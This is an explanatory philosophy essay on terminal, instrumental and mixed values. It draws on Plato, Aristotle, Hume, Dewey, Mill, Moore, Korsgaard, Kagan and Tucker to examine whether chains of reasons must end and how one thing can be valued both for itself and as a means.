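# Terminal and instrumental values: why many human values are both and depend on factual beliefs

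## What does it mean to value something for itself?

People want most things for the sake of something else and some things for their own sake. Philosophers have treated this distinction as basic to ethics since ancient Greece. Psychologists who survey people's values have borrowed its vocabulary but changed the meaning.

We can see the difference by repeatedly asking someone why she wants something. Suppose a woman buys a bus ticket because the bus goes to the hospital, where her brother is a patient. She wants to visit him because he is lonely on the ward. If a friend asks why his loneliness matters to her, she may well find the question odd. She wants him not to be lonely, and she does not want this in order to get anything else.

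A terminal value is something a person values for itself, apart from what it leads to. For her, that is her brother not being lonely. The ticket is an instrumental value, something she values because of what she expects it to bring about. If she also enjoys her brother's company, the visit is a mixed value, because she values it both for itself and for its effect on him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) has a similar chain, but about what is good rather than what somebody wants. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is good because it pleases them. Asked why that is good, a person may simply reply that it is good for people to be pleased. Philosophers disagree about whether every such chain has to stop somewhere.

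The word "expects" matters in the definition of instrumental value. A gambler who carries a rabbit's foot for luck values it instrumentally because he thinks it works, even though it does nothing. Instrumental value also comes from the value of something else. The ticket matters to the woman only because the visit does, so adding up the value of the ticket, the bus ride and the visit would count the visit three times.

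A person can value something for itself and still have a reason for valuing it. A man who loves a piece of music may explain that it is sad and very simple. These are features of the music, not things it does for him. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an experience may be good because it is pleasant, without getting its goodness from the goodness of anything else.

People can also value something for the sake of something else without valuing it only for its effects. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, gives the example of Rudolph, who values his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage. The ring may be useful, for example by reminding him of someone he loves, but he doesn't value it only for its uses. Langton calls his attitude extrinsic valuing and reserves "instrumental" for valuing something for its effects.

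Parts of a thing also differ from means to it. McAleer illustrates this with golf in *A Fresh Start*, a chapter on Plato. Driving to the course is a means to playing a round, whereas putting is part of the round. Similarly, enjoying a sunset is part of a good life rather than a means to getting one later.

### Glaucon's three classes of goods

The classic division of goods along these lines comes from Book II of Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon describes three kinds to Socrates. We welcome some goods, such as harmless pleasures, for their own sakes, whatever follows from them. We want others, such as knowledge, sight and health, both for themselves and for their results. Goods of the third kind benefit us but are disagreeable, such as physical training, caring for the sick, practising medicine and the various ways of making money. Glaucon thinks people choose these only for their rewards.

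He then asks where justice belongs. Socrates puts it with knowledge and health, among the things valued both for themselves and for their results, and he calls that the highest class. This may surprise a modern reader who thinks a thing wanted purely for itself is nobler than one that also brings other benefits. But a good of this kind gives a person everything that a harmless pleasure gives, and further goods too. Glaucon replies that most people would class justice as drudgery, something to practise for the sake of rewards and reputation and otherwise to avoid. Socrates spends much of the rest of the dialogue trying to show that they are wrong.

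The same thing can fall into different classes for different people. McAleer observes that some people love running, while others loathe it and run only for the benefits, though they enjoy having run. Flossing is onerous but beneficial for nearly everyone, and someone who enjoyed it would have unusual tastes but wouldn't be making a mistake.

Scholars disagree about whether Glaucon had the modern division in mind. On the usual reading he did, and goods like health are valuable both independently of their effects and because of them. *What are the Wages of Justice?* defends a rival reading, on which some effects of justice, such as the harmony it produces in the soul, are part of its value "because of itself". The "things that arise from it" are then only the rewards that depend on other people, or the gods, recognising a person as just. This reading has good textual support in the case of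 justice, since Socrates lists only rewards of this sort when he turns to what arises from it in Book X. It fits Glaucon's other examples less easily. Medical treatment makes a sick man well whether or not anybody notices, so the reading works only if Glaucon valued treatment for the money or honour the patient could win by it. On either reading, Glaucon recognises goods that people want for two kinds of reason.

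### What a person values and what is worth valuing

Glaucon asks two different questions without distinguishing them. The first, which things we welcome for their own sakes, is about people and their attitudes. The second, where justice belongs, is about what is worth valuing, which is a question for ethics. A report that most people find justice a burden does not settle the second question, and Socrates does not accept that it does. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, credits the German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband with an early version of the point that a valuation and a value need not coincide.

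Langton gives several cases in which the way people value a thing differs from the value it has. Money is useful, but a miser foolishly values it for its own sake. A child values a tattered teddy bear for itself, although Langton supposes that the bear has no value at all. Penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone discovered that it could cure infections. And a philistine who owns a Picasso values it only as a means of impressing his friends, and misses whatever else is valuable about it.

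Happiness is a less obvious case. On Langton's account, Kant agreed that we always value happiness for its own sake but denied that this proves it is good unconditionally. He thought that happiness is not good when the happy person has no trace of good will. Someone who rejects this view of happiness can still accept his point that everybody wanting something for itself does not prove it is worth wanting for itself.

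Terminal, instrumental and mixed values, as defined above, describe the person who does the valuing. The worth a thing has for its own sake, whether or not anyone values it, is usually called "final value". Money is a terminal value for the miser, but it has no final value. Specialists do not always distinguish the two. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, complain that a much-cited discussion of final value by the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard does not clearly separate what people value from what is valuable.

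Things can also be good in more than one sense. Health is good for the person who has it, even if he is a villain and one might reasonably think it bad that he flourishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes prudential goodness, which concerns a person's own interest, from moral goodness, the entry's main subject. Someone who says that health is good in itself may mean either.

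### Final, intrinsic, "end in itself"

A thing has value for its own sake if its value does not consist in serving something else. This differs from having value because of its internal properties, which means that the value depends only on what the thing is like in itself, apart from its history and its relations to other things. The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen may well be worth keeping for its own sake, but its value comes from what Lincoln did with it, and an exact copy would not have that value.

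On this usage the pen has final value without having intrinsic value, if "intrinsic value" means the value a thing has because of its internal properties alone. Many authors use "intrinsic value" more loosely, for final value in general. The looser use rests on an older assumption that the two always go together, which the British philosopher G. E. Moore made explicit in the early twentieth century. Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, separated the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goods from the distinction between final and instrumental goods. Philosophers have since disagreed about whether an end must have intrinsic value, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They also disagree about terminology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls "final value" the more suitable term but uses "intrinsic value" because it is traditional.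 Readers therefore have to check which sense an author intends.

Kant says that rational beings are "ends in themselves", with a dignity above all price. The phrase causes a different confusion because it looks like another synonym for a thing with final value, but an end in the everyday sense is a goal, something a person tries to bring about. A person who respects a colleague isn't trying to bring her about, since she already exists.

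If Kant were measuring how much goodness persons contain, then according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, persons would have infinite value, and our world would be the best of all possible worlds simply because it has rational beings in it. Kant explicitly rejects that conclusion elsewhere. The better interpretation is that he is concerned with how we ought to behave towards rational beings, which a list of someone's terminal values does not settle. For example, a passenger may value a taxi ride purely as a way of getting home and still owe the driver the treatment due to a person.

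The terms "terminal" and "instrumental" can also confuse readers in psychology, because one of the field's best-known surveys uses them. Milton Rokeach proposed in 1973 that everybody holds the same 36 values but ranks them differently. He called 18 of these terminal and 18 instrumental. His terminal values are desirable end-states, and *Values Theory and Research*, a reference article, lists freedom, equality, peace and salvation among them. His instrumental values are ways of behaving, such as politeness, honesty and obedience.

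This division does not match the philosophers' one. Many people value honesty for itself and would think less of an honest act done only for gain, yet honesty is on Rokeach's instrumental list. Peace is on the terminal list, though a merchant may want it chiefly because war is bad for trade. The two divisions are somewhat related, since Steinert describes Rokeach's instrumental values as preferable modes of behaviour "or means to achieve terminal values". But a respondent can rank honesty highly on the form without saying whether she wants it as a means.

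The labels drifted further in later work. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, describes a survey of 56 values in which those phrased as nouns are terminal and those phrased as adjectives are instrumental. His examples of the value type self-direction include "creativity", which is therefore terminal, and "curious", which is instrumental. But it would be hard to argue that people want creativity for itself and curiosity only for its results. A finding about "terminal values" in this branch of psychology is therefore not, on its own, evidence about what people value for itself.

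### When a means stops working

The difference shows when circumstances or beliefs change. A person who values something only as a means has no reason to keep valuing it once it stops working, or once she learns that it never worked. Suppose dentists found that flossing does nothing for the gums. Someone who flosses only for her gums would have no reason to continue, while someone who also enjoys flossing would still have that reason. Similarly, if the hospital sends the woman's brother home on the morning of her visit, she no longer has any use for the bus ticket, but she cares about him as much as before.

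Glaucon uses this against justice. He tells Plato's story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the kingdom. Presenting the common view, Glaucon says that a just man with such a ring would behave no better than an unjust one, because he would no longer need to fear anybody. If people value justice only as a means to safety and a good reputation, the ring leaves them no reason to be just, because it protects both however they act. A man who also values justice for itself still has a reason not to steal from the market when nobody can see him.

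## Must every chain of reasons end in something valued for itself?

Many philosophers have thought that a person who wants anything must want something for itself. David Hume gives the best-known illustration in the first appendix to *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say he wants to keep his health. If you ask why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. But Hume thinks he cannot give a reason for hating pain, because he does not hate it for the sake of anything further.

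Aristotle gives a shorter version near the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, he says, the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be empty and vain. Hume also rules out an infinite series. Neither of them discusses chains that go round in a circle, so a full statement of the argument needs an extra step:

1. The man wants exercise only as a means to something else, his health.
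2. If he wants health only as a means too, there is some further thing he wants it for, and the same applies to that.
3. So the chain goes on for ever, or it comes back to something earlier in the chain, or it reaches something he wants at least partly for itself.
4. It does not go on for ever. He has a limited number of wants, and if each depended on the next without end, he would have no reason to start.
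5. It does not just go round in a circle. If he wanted exercise only for his health, and health only so that he could exercise, he would have no reason to want either.
6. So the chain reaches something he wants at least partly for itself.

### What the argument proves

At most, the argument proves that each chain stops somewhere, not that they all stop at the same place. Every road may lead to a town without all roads leading to the same town. Critics have accused Aristotle of confusing the two claims because he goes on to speak of a single chief good. But his sentence begins with "if", so a more charitable reading is that he is only describing what would be true if there were one end for which we want everything else.

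Hume's own example contains two chains of reasons that end in different places. One ends in avoiding pain. But the man may also say that he needs his health to do his job, that he works to earn money, and that money buys pleasure, which is where the second chain ends. Showing that these two ends are the same would take a separate argument.

The value that ends a chain of reasons can also change during a person's life. At twenty, a man may run to win races and want to win for no further reason. At fifty, he may no longer care about winning and run to keep up with his children, whose company he enjoys for its own sake.

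The words "at least partly" also matter, because a chain of reasons can continue past something a person wants for itself. Aristotle, for example, thinks that we choose honour and pleasure both for themselves and for the sake of happiness. The argument also doesn't show that whatever ends the chain is worth wanting, since a miser's reasons end with money.

### Dewey and the roast pig

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that this picture misdescribes how people decide what to do. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argues that ends and means form a continuum. Suppose a woman needs money to open a shop. Raising the money is her goal for now, and later the open shop becomes a means to whatever she does next. Dewey was a pragmatist, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pragmatists think it is a mistake to look for a timeless list of things to pursue for their own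 sakes, because the solution to one problem becomes the source of another.

Dewey also thought that people form their ends in response to some particular trouble. According to McDonald, Dewey reserves the word "valuation" for cases where people need to bring about something they lack or protect something under threat. One of Dewey's examples is a doctor, who finds out what is wrong with a particular patient and works out how to put it right, rather than starting from an idea of perfect health and measuring treatments against it.

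Dewey takes one example from Charles Lamb's comic essay "A Dissertation upon Roast Pig". In it, people in ancient China eat their meat raw until a boy called Bo-bo accidentally burns down his father's cottage with a litter of pigs inside. He touches one of the pigs, burns his fingers, puts them in his mouth and finds that the crackling tastes good. After that, the family burns the cottage down every time the sow has a litter, and once the secret gets out, people set fire to houses all over the district. Much later, a sage discovers that people can cook a pig without burning down a house.

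Dewey thinks the joke depends on a mistake about ends. If an end had value apart from its means, these people would not be ridiculous, since they wanted roast pork and got it. Their method looks absurd only when we compare the pork with the houses they burned down and think of less destructive ways to cook. He adds that people's immediate enjoyment of the taste does not show that it has "intrinsic value", and that anyone who prizes the pork as an end is prizing the result of certain means.

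The story shows that people should not settle on an end without considering what they would lose by pursuing it. But someone who believes in terminal values can explain the joke equally well. Lamb's villagers may enjoy the dinner for itself, but they also care about having somewhere to live, and a dinner is not worth a house. Losing a house matters only because they care about the house, or about the warmth and safety it provides. When we judge an end by what we must give up for it, we are comparing it with other things we value. Bo-bo also liked his first taste of crackling before anybody had chosen a means of getting it.

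Dewey could accept this last point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*, he distinguishes valuing a thing, which may be as simple as a child's delight in ice cream, from evaluating it, which involves asking whether to value it. In the entry's example, a woman who cannot digest lactose likes ice cream but finds that it gives her a stomach ache. She could give it up, take pills or buy a lactose-free kind, and she chooses the last because it tastes just as good and the pills would be a nuisance. For Dewey, a judgment like hers is a prediction that she will value the consequences of acting in a certain way, and she tests it by acting that way.

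This is a sensible account of how people revise what they want. But the woman's test relies on her liking the taste and disliking the stomach ache. She can question those reactions too, though on Dewey's account she would do so by considering further consequences and how she values them. He therefore has a good argument that any stopping place can be questioned, but he has not shown that she could do without one.

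Dewey himself accepted in 1916 that something must be good in itself. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education*, he argues that otherwise we could never stop asking what an instrumental good is good for. He thinks pupils should at some time enjoy arithmetic for its own sake, just as they should enjoy poetry, and that those who never do will use arithmetic less well as a tool. Scholars disagree about whether his later theory still has room for intrinsic value.

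### Could all value be borrowed?

Monroe Beardsley, another American philosopher, took Dewey's suspicions further in his 1965 article "Intrinsic Value", arguing that all value is extrinsic. His claim is about what is good rather than what people want, but a version of the regress argument applies to goodness too. If one thing is good only because of another, and that is good only because of a third, it seems that something must be good in itself.

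Beardsley denies that every chain of reasons must end in something valued for itself, and his example is health. We learn that health is useful by watching what happens to people. Healthy people can get on with what they are doing, while illness creates problems and makes people less able to solve them. We can learn this without knowing of anything that is good in itself. He also claims that even if something did have intrinsic value, we could never know that it did, so its intrinsic value could play no part in our reasoning.

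Beardsley claims that nothing has intrinsic value. It doesn't answer him to say that, in such a complicated world, perhaps everything with intrinsic value also has extrinsic value, because that still assumes some things have intrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues instead that he goes too far. Even if we cannot know whether anything has intrinsic value, something may have it, and even if nothing has it, something could.

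That is correct, but it doesn't answer his practical complaint, since a kind of value that nobody could detect wouldn't help anyone decide what to do. The complaint is much weaker against a claim about what people value. Hume's man hates pain, and that is enough to explain why he exercises, even if he doesn't know whether pain is bad in itself.

Conee (1980) has a better answer to the health example, in an appendix to *Pleasure and intrinsic goodness* that shares its title with his later article, *Instrumental value without intrinsic value?* (1982). He points out that "instrumental value" has several meanings. Beardsley observed that health generally helps people get what they are after, but a good map does the same for a burglar. To know that health is good because of what it leads to, we would also have to know that people's pursuits are good or lead to something good.

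Conee does agree with Beardsley that, in one ordinary sense, a thing can have instrumental value even if it never leads to anything good in itself. The Dutch boy who plugged the dyke did something valuable because he prevented a catastrophe. A treatment that relieves pain is valuable even if the patient feels no positive pleasure afterwards. But these cases give little support to the view that chains of reasons never end. The treatment is worth having because pain is bad in itself, which is also where Hume's man stops giving reasons.

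Conee then turns from preventing harm to things that are useful because they contribute to something good. He asks whether there could be an endless series of these, each good only because it leads to the next. The philosophers Paul Taylor and Gilbert Harman had both said that the idea is consistent. Taylor imagined a world of "practical people" who know how to get things done but have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Conee replies that Taylor has described people who judge things to be good as means, but has not shown that anything in their world is good.

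In Conee's own argument, we imagine a world that contains nothing good in itself, collect every worthwhile thing in it that something else helped to cause, and add up their value. If we count the value of an effect, we can't also count the value its cause gets from it, just as we can't count both the hospital visit and the bus ticket. But each effect in the collection is worthwhile only because of what it causes in turn, which is also in the collection. Without double counting, only the value these things have in themselves remains. By assumption they have none, so the collection is worth nothing, and nothing else can become valuable by contributing to it.

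A defender of endless chains could argue that each thing gets its value from the next, and there is always a next one, so the value doesn't have to originate anywhere. This is hard to refute without assuming that value must originate somewhere. But an endless chain couldn't explain what people value, because each person has a finite number of wants. A chain of human wants that never stopped would have to return to an earlier want.

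### "Terminal genes"

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raises a different doubt, about whether values that look terminal really are. He compares them with genes. If we sorted genes by their role in evolution into instrumental ones, which help an organism reproduce, and terminal ones, which are the "payload" to be passed on, a plant's genes for chlorophyll would look terminal. They hardly ever change, and the plant's other genes evolve in ways that help pass them on, as we would expect if chlorophyll were the purpose of evolution.

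No gene is the final purpose that the other genes serve. The genes for chlorophyll came early, and later genes spread because they worked well alongside them. The chlorophyll genes could in principle be replaced, but it is hard to do that without breaking everything that now depends on them.

Ngo thinks that human values grow in much the same way. We begin with some early values and find strategies for achieving them, which become entrenched over time and lead to further strategies. If he is right, a value that looks terminal may only be an early one that many others now depend on. He suggests describing a person's goals by which have power over others and which are easiest to replace, without calling any of them terminal.

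A man has gone to church every Sunday since he was a child. He met his wife there, most of his friends belong to the congregation, and he organises his week around it. He would find it extremely hard to give up. This might be because he values worship for itself, or because stopping would disrupt so much of his life. The comparison with genes is a good reason not to assume that he values worship for itself just because he won't give up church.

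However, these are still two different explanations. We can ask whether he would want to continue worshipping if he could keep his marriage, friends and routine without it. If he would, he values worship for more than helping him keep them.

The comparison also fits some lives better than others. Some people organise forty years around a job and leave it gladly on the day their pension starts. Others love the sea on their first visit, before anything in their lives depends on it.

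### A web without terminal values

The remaining alternative is that values support one another in a web, without a foundation. Some philosophers hold a similar view of knowledge, that beliefs support each other as parts of a system, while others think beliefs rest on foundations, such as what we see and feel. Welchman describes Dewey as an opponent of foundations for both knowledge and values. Dewey denied that bare sensations amount to knowledge before we interpret them, and that our passions simply "give" us values.

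Suppose a woman swims because it helps her sleep, wants sleep because it helps her work, and works because her wages pay for the pool. If each of these matters to her only because of the next, she has no reason to keep the circle going. If she could painlessly stop needing all three, she would lose only means to things she no longer needed. Adding more activities and connections would make the circle bigger without giving her a reason to stay in it.

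The comparison with beliefs fails here. When many beliefs fit together, that may be some evidence that they are true, but one means being useful for getting another is no evidence that either is worth having.

A defender of the web might reply that the woman values the pattern as a whole. Dewey's *Educational Values* similarly describes living as the whole of which studies and other activities are ingredients, rather than as an end to which they are means. This view is attractive, but it does not eliminate terminal values. If the woman wants this life for its own sake, then her life as a whole is a terminal value for her, much as a round of golf is for a golfer who regards putting as part of it.

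More plausibly, she enjoys swimming and finds her work worthwhile, and each also helps her with the other. Her values need not all serve a single one. She can question any of them, as Dewey wanted, and some may have their place in her life mainly because they came early, as Ngo suggests. The regress argument is compatible with all of this, because it requires only that she cares about something in the web, or about the web itself, as more than a means.

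## How can one thing be valued both for itself and as a means?

A woman may swim both because she enjoys it and because it helps her sleep, and she could have either reason without the other. This is the simplest way to value something both for itself and as a means. People may also want something as part of a larger whole, as a golfer wants putting as part of a round. Or they may value something for its own sake, but only because it is useful or because of its history. Philosophers disagree about whether something can really be valuable for its own sake if its worth depends on its use or history.

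### Two separate reasons

Glaucon lists health among the goods we want both for themselves and for their results. A roofer likes feeling well and also needs a strong back for her job. We can test whether she values health only for its results by imagining those results removed. Suppose she retires on a full pension and no longer needs a strong back for anything. If she would still rather be well than ill, she values health for more than its results.

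Aristotle applies this test in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he says we would choose honour, pleasure, understanding and every virtue even if nothing came of them. G. E. Moore proposed a stricter test for what is good in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asks which things we would judge to be good if they existed "in absolute isolation". Isolation removes a thing's history and surroundings as well as its effects. A universe containing only Lincoln's pen would have no Lincoln and no slaves for him to free, so someone who treasures the pen for its history could not expect it to pass Moore's test, even if she has no wish to use it.

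Aristotle's milder test can also mislead if we remove too little or too much. The retired roofer may want to be healthy so that she can play with her grandchildren, an effect we forgot to remove. But climbing the stairs without pain is part of being healthy rather than a result of it, and if we take away every ability of this kind, hardly any health is left to value.

A person may also value something for itself, but not enough to pursue it for that reason alone. A man who enjoys cooking and saves money by it may stop once he can afford restaurants. Stopping doesn't show that he never enjoyed cooking, only that he didn't enjoy it enough to keep doing it when he no longer needed to save money.

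### Part of a larger whole

Aristotle thinks we also choose honour, pleasure and virtue for the sake of happiness, because we believe that through them we will be happy. He may mean that they cause happiness, but many scholars think he means that they are parts of a happy life, as putting is part of golf. On that reading, it is easy to see how we can choose them both for themselves and for the sake of happiness. If a woman spends the evening with friends because friendship is part of the life she wants, she is not using them to get something else.

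We can tell a part from a means by asking whether something else would do the same job. A golfer who usually drives to the course could take a taxi and play the same round. He could not replace the putting, because without it he would be playing a different game.

However, this does not show whether he values putting for itself. One golfer hates putting and does it only because golf requires it. Another loves it and practises on the carpet at home. Putting is part of the game for both, but only the second values it for itself. Even for him, it is not strictly a mixed value, because a round of golf is not an effect of putting. It would be a mixed value if he also putted to calm his nerves.

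In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argues that happiness, by which he means pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing people want as an end. He accepts that some people want virtue for its own sake, but answers that for them virtue has become "a part of the end", just as money has for those who have come to love it for itself. He also regards music and health as parts of happiness rather than as means to something separate.

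In section 43 of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore rejects Mill's claim that money can become part of a person's happiness. A miser's coins are pieces of metal in a box, so they cannot be part of a pleasant feeling. Moore says that if we cannot tell coins from feelings, we may as well say that a cab-horse is indistinguishable from St Paul's Cathedral. He adds that if the miser wants the coins for themselves, this contradicts Mill's view that people want only pleasure for itself. Henry Sidgwick had already complained that Mill confuses money and virtue with the pleasure people get from them.

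The objection is right about the coins, and it also raises a problem for Mill's account of virtue. Suppose a woman finds a wallet and returns it. If she only wants the warm feeling honesty gives her, honesty is a means for her, and she does not love it as Mill describes. If she wants to be honest whatever she feels, she wants something besides pleasure.

The best defence of Mill relies on "a pleasure" meaning something a person enjoys, rather than a feeling. When we say that gardening is one of a man's pleasures, we mean the gardening itself, not a feeling it gives him. On this reading, a happy life consists of activities that a person enjoys, and acting honestly can be one of them. Owning and counting coins could also be part of the miser's happiness, though the coins themselves are still not.

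This defence seems to conflict with Mill's definition of happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. A liar who has forgotten all his lies may feel exactly as pleased with himself as an honest man does. If honesty itself is part of the honest man's happiness, the liar's happiness lacks something even though he feels just as much pleasure.

Mill's claim that people want only happiness also becomes much less informative, because counterexamples are hard to think of if anything a person enjoys and wants for itself counts as part of his happiness. One might be a terrified soldier who enjoys nothing about staying at his post but stays because he thinks it would be shameful to run. The defence shows how a person can value honesty both for itself and as part of a happy life, but it doesn't show that people want only happiness.

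### The coat and the frying pan

A beautiful tool seems to be a different case again. Tucker's *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* (2016) collects the best-known examples to argue against them. One is Korsgaard's mink coat. People who want mink coats would not exchange them for plastic parkas, even if the parkas were warmer. Someone might put a mink coat on a list of things she has always wanted, next to travel and peace of mind. But if people did not feel the cold, nobody would think about coats.

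Korsgaard concludes that people can value the coat partly for its own sake, but only under certain conditions. Fletcher (2008) notes in *On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value* that Korsgaard says the same about handsome china and "gorgeously enameled frying pans", which people may choose for their own sakes provided they are useful.

Suppose a cook owns one of these pans. A friend offers to swap it for a plain steel pan that cooks just as well, and she refuses. Later the enamelled pan cracks and she throws it away. Her refusal suggests that she valued the pan for more than its usefulness, yet she lost interest in it once it was useless.

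The test that worked for health gives the wrong answer here. If the pan were no longer useful, the cook would value nothing about it, so she seems to have valued it only as a means. We also need to ask whether she would accept an equally useful replacement. Even if she refuses the steel pan, she may do so because the enamelled one impresses her guests, which is another use. A cook who hangs the cracked pan on the wall because it is beautiful has two separate reasons for valuing it, like the woman who swims.

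### Two distinctions

Korsgaard separates two distinctions to make room for cases like the coat. As Langton explains them, one is about how people value a thing, as an end or as a means, and the other is about where its value comes from, the thing itself or something outside it. Korsgaard thinks it is a mistake to merge them. If a thing has value in itself whenever somebody values it as an end, then anything that anyone happens to want has value in itself. But if, as Moore says, the value of ends must come from within them, then their goodness has nothing to do with whether anybody cares about them.

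Keeping the distinctions apart gives four combinations:

| | Its value comes from the thing itself | Its value comes from outside it |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone values it as an end** | A good will, in Kant's view | A mink coat |
| **Someone values it as a means** | A person whom a schemer uses for his own plans | A bus ticket |

In Langton's example, a schemer wrongly values a person only as a means. The example shows that someone can treat a thing as a means even when it has value in itself.

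Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that the "source" of a thing's value can mean either the features it is valued for or whatever makes those features count. In chess, a move is legal because of where the pieces stand, but the rules that make it legal depend on conventions among players. A woman may love a shell for its shape and colour. Even if the shell has value only because someone loves it, she loves it for features of the shell itself. Korsgaard therefore needs more than the claim that our desires give things their value; she needs examples of things that people value for their own sake because of facts outside those things, such as what they are used for or who once owned them.

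Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think that Princess Diana's admirers can value one of her dresses for its own sake, just because it was hers. They argue that a wish to feel connected to her may explain why an admirer came to care about the dress, but it doesn't follow that the admirer values it as a means to that connection. They compare the dress with a wilderness that no human being has touched, which we may value for being untouched even if we could never go there.

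They also suggest that rarity may matter, since each of Napoleon's hats might be worth less if many had survived. The philosopher Gwen Bradford pointed out in 2023 that the idea that uniqueness makes things more valuable is in tension with the idea that we have some reason to promote whatever is good. Suppose a collector owns the last two copies of a stamp. If being unique added enough to a stamp's value, he would have a reason to burn one of them. Doing so might make him money, but it is hard to believe that it would make the world better. So we should be careful about treating rarity as a source of final value. The history of Diana's dress does not raise the same difficulty, because destroying something else cannot give the dress more of that history.

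Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, argues that we should at least leave open the possibility that a thing's value for its own sake sometimes depends partly on its instrumental value. If Lincoln's pen is valuable for its own sake, he thinks, most or all of that value comes from what it was once used to do. He also mentions a racing car, which a man might treasure because it can go extremely fast, although he has nowhere to drive it.

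### Tucker's argument

Tucker thinks none of these things can have final value. He calls a thing's value derivative if it has that value because something else is valuable, and he argues that final value cannot be derivative. His argument about the pen goes like this:

1. If the pen is valuable for its own sake, that is because it was useful.
2. Its usefulness was valuable because something else was good, namely the freedom it helped to bring about.
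3. If one thing is true because of a second, and the second is true because of a third, then the first is true because of the third.
4. So if the pen is valuable for its own sake, that is because something else is good.
5. But nothing can be valuable for its own sake because something else is good.
6. So the pen is not valuable for its own sake.

Kagan supplies the first step, and the same argument applies to the coat, since Korsgaard thinks its value depends on its keeping people warm. The dress needs a different first step, because Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen do not say that it is valuable because it is useful. Tucker thinks the dress's value would be different if Diana had been a villain, so it must depend on the value of her life.

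That seems right about Diana, but it works less well for another of Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's examples, a gun used at Verdun. The battle was a catastrophe, but someone may value the gun because the battle was important, without thinking that anything good came of the battle. Tucker could say that importance is a kind of value, but he would have to argue for this, because an event can be important because it was terrible.

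An opponent could also try to weaken the definition by saying that a value is derivative only if it depends *entirely* on the value of something else. The pen's value also depends on what happened at Lincoln's desk, so it would then not be derivative. Tucker has a good reply, which is that hardly any value would be derivative on this definition. A knife is useful partly because cutting things is worthwhile and partly because of its shape, so even its usefulness would no longer count as derivative.

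He does not claim his argument covers every example. He admits that it isn't clear how it would apply to a forest untouched by human hands, though he is confident there is another way to handle that case.

Tucker says the pen's value is sentimental. On his account, a letter from a friend has sentimental value for someone if it can stir her feelings, whether or not it brings about anything worth having. He thinks something that isn't valuable merely as a means need not be valuable as an end. A good toaster, for example, is good as a toaster, which is a third kind of goodness. Fletcher counts sentimental value as a kind of final value, but he uses "final" to mean only the opposite of instrumental, so the disagreement is partly about a word. Still, sentimental value in Tucker's sense doesn't fully describe how people treat such things, because a widow who runs back into a burning house for her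 husband's letters isn't doing it so that they can go on stirring her feelings.

### Does the pen borrow its value?

We can dispute the fifth step of Tucker's argument. A bus ticket is valuable only as a means to the journey, so it is worthless once the journey is over. The pen served its purpose in 1863, yet Kagan thinks that destroying it now would be a loss. Perhaps the pen is worth caring about because freedom is valuable, although caring about the pen is not just a way of caring about freedom.

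Gratitude works like this. A sailor saves a man from drowning, and he is grateful to her for the rest of his life. His gratitude makes sense because his life was worth saving, but it isn't an indirect concern for himself. He cares about her for her own sake, and would want her to be happy even at a time when he didn't much care whether he lived.

*Final Value and Fitting Attitudes* (2016), a blog post replying to Tucker, argues more generally that a thing has final value if it deserves to be desired or cared about non-instrumentally, even if the reason it deserves this involves the value of something else. A reader objects in the comments that a patient may hope an x-ray shows no broken bone because this would be a sign of good health, not a means to it, yet that hardly gives the x-ray final value. The blogger replies that another equally informative sign would do just as well, whereas nothing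 could replace Lincoln's pen.

Being irreplaceable isn't enough to make something valued for itself. The only key to a safe is irreplaceable if nobody can make another, but it is still just a means of opening the safe. Nor is being irreplaceable necessary, since people enjoy a pleasant hour for itself even if another hour would have been just as pleasant. The author's better answer is that we have no reason to care about the x-ray beyond our reason to care about the patient's health. But if vandals destroyed the pen, we might reasonably be upset about the pen itself, even though the slaves would be no less free.

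This reply shows that Tucker's conclusion depends on his account of final value. He is right about the pen if final value is value that does not depend on the value of anything else. But if having final value means deserving to be valued for more than one's effects, his argument does not rule the pen out. His account has the advantage of picking out the values that explain all the others, while the other account stays closer to the way we care about particular things and people.

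In a later paper, *From an Axiological Standpoint*, Tucker offers another way to describe these cases. Suppose we think that a friendship between Linus and Sally is good only if it makes them happy. We could say that the friendship has final value under that condition, but Tucker thinks we should say that the good thing is their happy friendship. We should not count both, because that would count the same good twice.

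This description fits the cook's pan well, since she may simply want a beautiful pan that works, and a cracked one is not what she wanted. It fits Diana's dress less well. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that this sort of move gets the explanation backwards. An admirer is glad that the dress still exists because she values the dress. Tucker is right that nobody can have a dress as a goal, since a goal is something to bring about. But a person can cherish a dress, which is more than wanting something to be the case.

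### Can a means have its value in itself?

Tucker's argument would remove the best-known examples of things that are valuable for their own sake because of facts outside them. Even if he is right, final value and intrinsic value might still differ, because a means might also have intrinsic value.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that a thing can have instrumental value because of its internal properties, since that value can consist in what the thing is disposed to do. A painkiller, for example, has the power to relieve a headache because of its chemistry, even if nobody ever takes it, and an exact copy would have the same power. If the painkiller's instrumental value consists in that power, then its value depends on its internal properties. It is still only a means, so depending on internal properties cannot be what makes something valuable as an end. *Intrinsic value and intrinsic properties*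 also accepts that a thing can be valuable as a means because of its own nature.

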